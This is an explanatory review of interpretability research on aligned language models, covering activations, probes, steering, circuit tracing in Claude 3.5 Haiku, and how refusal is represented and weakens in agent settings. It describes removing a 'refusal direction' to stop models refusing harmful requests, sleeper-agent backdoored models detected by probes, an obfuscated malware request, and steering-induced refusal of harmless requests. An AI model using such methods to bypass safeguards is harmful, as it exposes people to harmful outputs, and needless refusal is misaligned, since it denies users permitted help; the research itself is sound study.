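# How the internal behaviour of aligned language models depends on context, and what interpretability has established about it

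## What happens inside a language model as its context grows, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do agents, which are programs in which a model also calls tools and acts on the results. A model's context is all the text available to it when it makes a prediction, including the developer's instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages, any documents, and the output of any tools. The context may be only a few dozen words in a first exchange, but it can grow as long as a book in a long agent session.

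Interpretability studies what happens inside such a network between the context and the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's mechanistic branch, which relates the network's internal computations to its behaviour. Researchers have found internal quantities that track whether a model will refuse a request, whether it treats a statement as true, and whether it keeps to its usual assistant character. Most of these findings come from short prompts, often a single question. This is partly because most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one particular token, as Barez and colleagues note, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. Whether the findings carry over to the fortieth message of a conversation is a separate question, and posing it properly requires some knowledge of how text moves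 through the network.

### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as a running example. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and keeps 768 numbers for each position in the text. Each starting list encodes the token and its position, and the lists then pass through 12 layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token position.

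Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the list it receives, so the activation at any layer equals the starting list plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text, and starts again.

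Attention is the only way information from earlier text reaches a later position. In the phrase "the river bank", it brings information from "river" to the position of "bank", which lets the model tell the edge of a river from a financial institution (Türkoğlu (2026) uses much the same example in *Large Language Models*). Several attention heads run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position it can attend to. The match between the query and each key gives that position a score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream at the current position.

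Heads can also work in sequence. Elhage and colleagues traced a simple case in two-layer models. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. In the first layer, one head records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". In the second layer, another head, at the final B, attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability that C comes next. The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. This one is called the induction circuit, and its only function is to use context.

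Context length also affects attention through the softmax step. The weights must sum to one, so each added token reduces the share left for the others. If one earlier token scores 5 points above all the others, and the others tie, it gets 60 per cent of the weight among 100 visible tokens and about 1.5 per cent among 10,000. A trained model can offset this dilution by producing larger gaps between scores, so the arithmetic alone does not predict how a given head will behave in a long context.

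### Why earlier activations do not change

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model writes from left to right, so later tokens do not exist when it writes each one, and training has to impose the same restriction. A causal mask does this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which turns those scores into weights of exactly zero.

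Adding text therefore leaves every earlier activation unchanged. Pakniyat proves this layer by layer. A new token adds one row to the table of initial vectors without changing the existing rows. Attention is the only step that combines rows, and its mask gives the new row zero weight when computing the old ones. So if the old rows enter a layer unchanged, they also leave it unchanged, and this holds for every layer. Software takes advantage of this by storing and reusing the keys and values of past tokens.

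There are exceptions outside the standard design. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a variant that keeps updating the keys of earlier tokens as the text grows. More commonly, an application deletes or rewrites part of the context. Every model has a maximum context length (1,024 tokens for GPT-2 small), and in Pakniyat's formal description, a text that exceeds the limit loses its oldest tokens. The proof covers only text added at the end. If earlier text changes, the model has to recompute the activations at every later position.

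The activations at the first message stay the same when the tenth arrives. The tenth message occupies new positions with their own activations, which may represent the same question differently, and this is the sense in which a representation "changes over a conversation". In the standard experiment, from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) took a yes/no question, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and attached an answer. They placed the pair after an empty prompt, then after one turn of a conversation (a user message and the model's reply), then after two, and so on, each time recording the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". Only the preceding text differs, so any difference between the recordings must come from the context.

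### What post-training adds

Models acquire their general abilities in pretraining, where they learn to predict text from very large collections. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) divides into two steps, turns it into an assistant. First, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Then people compare alternative responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Some methods skip the second network and train the model directly on the comparisons.

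An aligned model is a language model that has had post-training meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. The term doesn't guarantee that the model has these qualities. Türkoğlu gives the early example of InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely known aligned model. It produced fewer toxic continuations than its predecessor GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. The effect of the training on toxicity therefore depended on the context. InstructGPT's two post-training steps together took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

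Post-training also teaches the model the layout of a conversation. Developers put each message into a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that show where the message begins and whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the ordinary version of the model is trained to predict every assistant turn, with all other tokens used only as context. The reasoning version is trained to predict only the last assistant turn, so the developers split each conversation into up to five training samples, each ending at a different assistant turn. At this stage, both versions learn to write only the assistant's turns. Markers and speaker roles therefore affect the model's internals in ways that plain text does not.

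### Reading a property from an activation

An activation is a list of numbers, which interpretability researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a vector in that space, and projecting an activation onto it measures how much of the direction is present. In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, if an activation is (2, 1) and a direction of length one is (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding three times the direction to the activation gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of 5.

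To find a direction for a property, researchers usually collect two sets of examples, such as true and false statements, and subtract the average activation of one set from that of the other. They find the refusal direction this way, using harmful and harmless requests. The property is called a feature, meaning something about the input or the model's own processing that the activations represent. Many papers apply the word to anything that can be read out of the activations, but Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that also influence behaviour. Treating features as single directions is an approximation that works only for some properties, because some features lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. When researchers do not know in advance which features to look for, they may train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation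 as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. In the simplest case it is a direction plus a threshold. In the toy model, a probe might label every activation with a projection above 1 as "true". Probes are cheap, and they can work well on examples unlike those that trained them. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from a question as generic as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

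A probe's high accuracy shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Naseem (2026) repeats this warning for alignment research in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. The property may be left over from an earlier step, with no later layer using it. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even learn to produce the right labels from noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

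If a probe relies on a property that only accompanies the one it is meant to detect, this may not matter much for a safety filter, which only has to flag the right cases. It matters more in long contexts, because the probe works only while the two properties occur together, and during a conversation one can appear without the other.

### Showing that the model uses it

Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing its activations as it runs and observing the effect on the output. There are several kinds of these causal interventions.

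Steering adds a direction to the activations, as in the step from 2 to 5 above. If adding the refusal direction makes a model decline harmless requests, the direction influences refusal. Removal subtracts the activation's component along the direction. For example, subtracting twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto the direction is zero. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that component. If the behaviour survives, we can conclude little, because the same information may reach the output by another path.

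Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Du, Li and colleagues used it in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) to find where models hold facts about cities. They ran a model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one with the same number of tokens, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then reran the false statement with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the true run, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and token position and averaged the results over 238 such pairs. Three positions strongly influenced the verdict: the city, the country and the last token.

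Du and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the maps of influential positions were nearly the same for the pretrained and the fully post-trained model, with correlations above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Patching activations from the pretrained model into the post-trained one almost always worked. The reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The direction for truth also stayed much the same, while the direction for refusal differed. These results are good evidence about where an aligned model's internals come from, but only in nearly empty contexts, because the statements were one line long and followed four short examples.

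Interventions also have weaknesses. Steering can push an activation to values it never takes in normal use, change the output through a path the model does not normally use, or disturb several features at once. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. To support a claim that a particular circuit produces a behaviour, they ask for two tests, and few circuits fully pass both. Disabling the circuit should damage the behaviour, and running the circuit while the rest of the network receives activations from another input should reproduce it.

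### Three ways to depend on context

Suppose the toy direction (0.6, 0.8) separates true from false statements in short prompts, where one statement has a projection of 2 onto it. Twenty turns later, an experimenter tests the statement again and the model behaves differently. At least three different things could explain the change.

The feature's value may have changed. In that case, high projections still go with statements that the model treats as true, and the projection of 0.5 means that the model treats this statement as more doubtful than before. A probe along this direction measures the change correctly.

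Alternatively, the meaning of the direction may have changed. The projection might still be 2, but high values now go with false statements, or with whatever the assistant's current character would be expected to assert. The probe still gives high-confidence readings, and its output alone cannot reveal that they are wrong. To detect the error, the experimenter has to test the probe at the later point in the conversation, on statements whose truth is known independently. In such a test by Lampinen and colleagues, the direction they had identified for factuality came to favour the wrong answers to questions on the topic of the conversation, but still sorted answers to general-knowledge questions roughly as before.

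The third possibility is that the projection and its meaning are intact but later layers no longer use the projection. A familiar example would be a model that answers a question about a document wrongly even though a probe can still read the right answer from its activations. Only an intervention can show this, in which the experimenter adds the same amount of the direction early and late in the conversation and compares how much the output changes.

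In practice, the three explanations are hard to tell apart with one method. A study that reports only probe readings or only steering effects leaves at least two of them open. For example, Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a single direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. That result alone could mean either that the direction's meaning has changed or that the model has stopped using it.

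### What varies besides length

A long conversation differs from a short prompt in at least five ways, and most experiments vary several of them together, so a difference between the first turn and the fortieth is not necessarily due to length.

Length is the number of tokens, which determines how many positions share the model's attention and how high the position numbers go. The number of turns can vary independently of length, since 10,000 tokens may be one pasted report or a hundred short exchanges. An experimenter can separate the two by presenting the same text both as a single message and split across several turns. Content is what the text is about. Forty turns about cooking and forty turns about whether the model is conscious may be equally long but have very different effects on how the model handles a question about its inner life. Padding a short prompt with irrelevant text tests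 the effect of length while adding little relevant content, and changing the topic while keeping the length and number of turns fixed tests the effect of content.

Format is the kind of text the context appears to be, such as a chat with its markers, a story, a list of examples, a file, or the output of a tool. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a story clearly framed as science fiction shifted the model's representations much less than conversations did, which suggests that format matters a good deal.

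Role concerns who is speaking. The same sentence can appear in the system prompt, a user's message, the assistant's own reply or a tool's output, and training gives these slots different functions. Role also includes the character the model is playing, which a conversation can establish without naming it. Many experiments control role with a replayed conversation, in which the experimenter gives the model a transcript written elsewhere as if it had taken part. A model's activations depend only on the tokens it receives, so replaying its own earlier transcript produces the same activations as the first time, apart from rounding. A transcript by another author, however, may contain assistant replies that this model would rarely have produced. To test whether that mattered, Lampinen and colleagues repeated one of their conversations live with the model under study, Google's Gemma 3, keeping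 the user's messages as close to the original as the model's replies allowed. The representations changed in much the same way as they had in the replay.

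## Which circuits have been traced in aligned models, and how much do they explain?

Circuit tracing starts from a token that the model has produced and works backwards to the internal steps that led to it, whereas a probe or steering experiment starts from a property that the researcher has chosen, such as truth or refusal. The most detailed results for an aligned model come from two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

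### Building an attribution graph

Many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training penalises inaccurate outputs and having many features active at once. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token position.

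Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers make the replacement agree exactly with the original by adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output and by copying the original's attention patterns (its softmax weights). These corrections guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

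With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. An earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight that is constant for that prompt. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), a "capital" feature (activation 3, weight 1) and an error term that contributes −1. Its total input is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows, which form paths from the prompt to the output token.

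The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths, then removes the lowest-scoring nodes. The default settings remove about 90 per cent of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand and label the groups.

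The arrows describe the replacement model, so they are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues change a group of features in the original model, often to the negative of their normal values, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In the toy example, setting "Texas" to zero should reduce the input to "Austin" from 4 to 2. The researchers give most weight to changes in the output, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the agreement on intermediate features.

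Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt has a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas plus "capital" to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate Texas step on this prompt.

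Lindsey and colleagues traced other computations in the same way. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" can become active at the line break, before it starts the line, and changing those features at that point changes how the line ends. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made it answer 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

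### The circuit for "I can't answer that"

Lindsey and colleagues also traced what determines whether Haiku answers a question about a person. Haiku completes the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although Batkin is not a known athlete. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, its reply is an apology for having no record of him.

The researchers built a graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. The "can't answer" features are on by default in a chat because they receive input directly from features that are active in any text laid out as one. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which the parts of Batkin's name activate and which also seem to be on by default for any name.

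If declining is the default, something must suppress it when the model knows the answer. The study looked for this mechanism using a prompt about Michael Jordan. Attribution graphs normally show only active features and so leave out suppressed ones. The study therefore compared the two prompts and traced the inputs to the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt as well. Features for Michael Jordan activate a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features. The path to "Basketball" then determines the model's answer.

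Two interventions support this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit also explains a real error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active, even though its answer was wrong. Strongly suppressing these features made Haiku decline to answer. Familiarity with the name had apparently switched off the default of declining, and Haiku then gave a plausible guess.

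Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, and the interventions that worked were generally large compared with the features' normal activations. The team disabled some parts of the circuit and activated others, but did not run the circuit while the rest of the network received another input, which is the second test Barez and colleagues ask for. Still, the finding agrees with earlier work on other models, in which researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and showed that these features affect whether a model answers.

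All of these prompts were single questions. In a longer conversation, the user might have said ten turns earlier that Batkin plays cricket. The model would then have to retrieve that information through attention, and the traced circuit doesn't show whether the retrieved information would activate the same "known answer" features.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The prompts are short. The Dallas prompt has nine words, and one of the longer ones, a description of a patient with breathlessness, has about a hundred. An experienced person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and testing it can take longer. Each graph explains one output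 token, so explaining a long conversation would take a great many graphs, or a coarser kind of graph whose nodes are whole turns.

The size of the graph is another obstacle. At 235 active features per position, a 100-token prompt gives about 23,500 feature nodes before pruning, and a 100,000-token context would give 23.5 million. The number of possible arrows grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

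The features also leave part of the computation unexplained. For Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, and these errors enter the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation. Some prompts produce more error than others. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They attribute this to the prompt being unlike typical text. A long agent session full of tool output may also be unlike the dictionary's training text, so a low average error on ordinary passages is weak evidence that the error would be low there.

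Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions across many features. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they perturbed both the original and the corrected replacement, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore useful for finding candidate mechanisms, but a graph that shows nothing alarming is poor evidence of safety. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the method would quite likely miss an important computation.

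### Why did the model attend there?

The graphs' most serious omission for long contexts is how the model computes its attention patterns. They show what information moved from one position to another, but they take the attention weights from the original model as given. This matters less in a nine-word prompt, where the information could have come from only a few places. But in a long conversation, much of the model's task may be to find the relevant sentence among thousands, and the graphs don't explain how it does that.

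The gap is visible even in short prompts. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that features for "Sally" at the earlier position promoted "Sally" at the end, but not why the model attended to that position, which is the main point of an induction circuit.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part in July 2025. They write an attention head's query-key score in terms of the two activations and one fixed matrix, W:

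score = (activation at current position)ᵀ × W × (activation at earlier position)

If each activation is written as a sum of features plus an error, multiplying out the formula for the attention score gives one term for every pair of features, one from each position. A pair with activations 2 and 3 and an interaction weight of 0.5 adds 3 to the score. The largest terms show which combinations of features made the head attend to that position. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. To make this manageable, it uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. This makes influences through the MLPs nonlinear, so the result may hold only for the particular prompt.

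In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads combined two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at the position of "Sally" made the model produce generic aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". This effect required intervening on about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. Holding the other heads' attention fixed reduced the number needed by more than half, which suggests that later heads compensate when earlier ones fail.

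They also returned to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Certain attention heads attend to the right option because it carries "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's choice. It is still unclear how the model assigns these features to 1945, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from the question.

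The method still has a large gap for long contexts. It explains attention scores but not how positions compete through the softmax, so it would give the same explanation for a score that draws most of the attention in a short context and little in a long one. Kamath and colleagues have the scores for every position but no automatic way to identify which competing positions matter. They also set aside the effect of token position, which would be needed to explain how a model picks the most recently mentioned of several aunts.

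A head's role in one prompt also does not show what it does elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used a broad collection of text to examine the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find earlier content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it forward, though the researchers are not fully convinced that this is a single behaviour.

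Another head in the same study shows how earlier text can change what attention responds to. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The later head, which tends to connect places that don't belong together, responded to that information. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The words alone would not have explained the attention to "a". Longer contexts give positions more opportunity to carry such information.

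Researchers outside Anthropic can now do similar work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for models with public weights. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with a separate kind of node for attention that a team at Fudan University developed. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead finds the parts of the activations that two positions use to match and calculates how much of the attention score those parts leave unexplained.

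### Learned features or neurons?

All these graphs get their features from a second network. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this second network may be unnecessary, because the model's own neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed.

The usual case for learned features rests on superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Each neuron would then help represent many unrelated concepts, and only a learned dictionary could separate them. Early evidence suggested that neurons were hard to interpret, since automated descriptions worked for only about 1.7 per cent of them in a 2023 OpenAI project. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction and interpretability when weak activations were ignored, but they note that the same graph-building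 steps work with neurons and can give useful results.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers misread the evidence for superposition. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

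His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in those blocks to zero at each step raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only this description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

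Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same word. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. In many earlier studies, researchers judged neurons by the text that activates them, which may explain part of the disagreement with these findings.

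The evidence on sparsity is less favourable than the single Qwen result suggests. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent extra loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A circuit diagram made of neurons could therefore become harder to read as models grow, even if each neuron has a clear description.

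Learned features also have problems. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so what looks like one concept may be spread over many narrow features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that neurons do mix several features, but that even perfect features would not make a model's weights easy to read. The features all interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, which creates connections between them that are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that concepts overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If so, neurons would be the better unit for describing what MLPs compute, but residual stream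 activations would still need to be decomposed in some way.

The choice between neurons and trained methods may depend on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team now puts more effort into work that could help safety within about 18 months, including monitoring activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

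None of the main results for neurons or transcoder features separates short contexts from long ones. Training fixes the vectors that both add to the residual stream, so a longer conversation cannot change them. It can still change when a neuron or feature becomes active and how later layers use its output. A neuron description or feature label that predicts activations well on ordinary passages might therefore fail late in a long agent session.

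## How do aligned models represent refusal, and what weakens it in agent settings?

Researchers can count refusals more easily than most trained behaviours, because most replies either decline a request or help with it. For a time, refusal also seemed to have a very simple internal basis. The best-known account of it uses only one direction in the residual stream, whereas circuit tracing breaks a behaviour down into many features or neurons.

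That account comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the chat-template tokens between the instruction and the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations on the harmful and harmless instructions.

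Each layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and the team kept the one that influenced refusal most while changing other behaviour least. Removing this direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, while adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

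The models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, but every prompt was a single short instruction. The calculation of the "refusal direction" also compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones. Because these models refused nearly all the harmful requests, the two comparisons are nearly the same, and the direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to decline, or some of both.

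### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*). Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the instruction. They also note that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally judges harmless.

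Harmfulness and refusal are also easiest to read at different token positions. *HARC* (2026) reads harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers.

Refusals can therefore fall for at least two reasons. The model may no longer register that a request is harmful, or it may register the harm and comply anyway. Counting refusals cannot distinguish between these, and neither can measuring an activation direction that mixes harmfulness with refusal.

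### Many directions with similar effects

More than one direction in a model's activation space can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for regions of that space in which every direction controls refusal. They found cones, each made up of all the weighted sums of a few basis directions with no negative weights. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, these cones had up to five dimensions.

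In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts, most of which a model should decline or should not answer directly. Some asked for hate speech or help with crimes, some were too incomplete to answer, and some assumed that the model had a body or abilities it lacks. One set instead consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Each set gave its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

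Despite this, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. For example, directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced mentions of harm and illegality.

Steering along different refusal directions has similar effects partly because the directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one also adds 5 units of the other. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to one or a few kinds. The steering comparison is rather coarse, though. At the main strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92 per cent of the harmful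 test prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones whichever direction was used, which leaves little room for differences to show. Suppressing the safety direction revealed clearer differences. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in the sets about incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests.

A model may say "I can't help with that" for safety reasons or because it lacks the information. To compare these two cases, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, and another for the private number of a real person, which it should not give. Each has an almost identically worded control that the model can answer.

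Subtracting the model's activations on control prompts from its activations on refused prompts gave one direction for safety refusals and another for knowledge refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models (three standard models and a further-trained version of each). A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their controls with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

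Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify". A shared component commits the model to refusing, and the last layers then add the reason, favouring words such as "presently" for missing knowledge and "illegal" or "privacy" for safety. In this scheme, the circuit behind Claude 3.5 Haiku's apology about Michael Batkin would produce a knowledge-based refusal. The evidence covers only clear cases, because the team kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended. It also covers only single turns, although earlier messages could give a model either kind of reason to refuse.

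### From chatbot to agent

Refusal matters more in agents than in chatbots, because an agent that complies with a harmful request may transfer money or expose private records, while a chatbot only produces text. Refusal also fails more often in agents. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text and found that tool use raised the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse, in every model and on every benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 13.6 to 18.1 per cent. The increase can be far larger in small open models.

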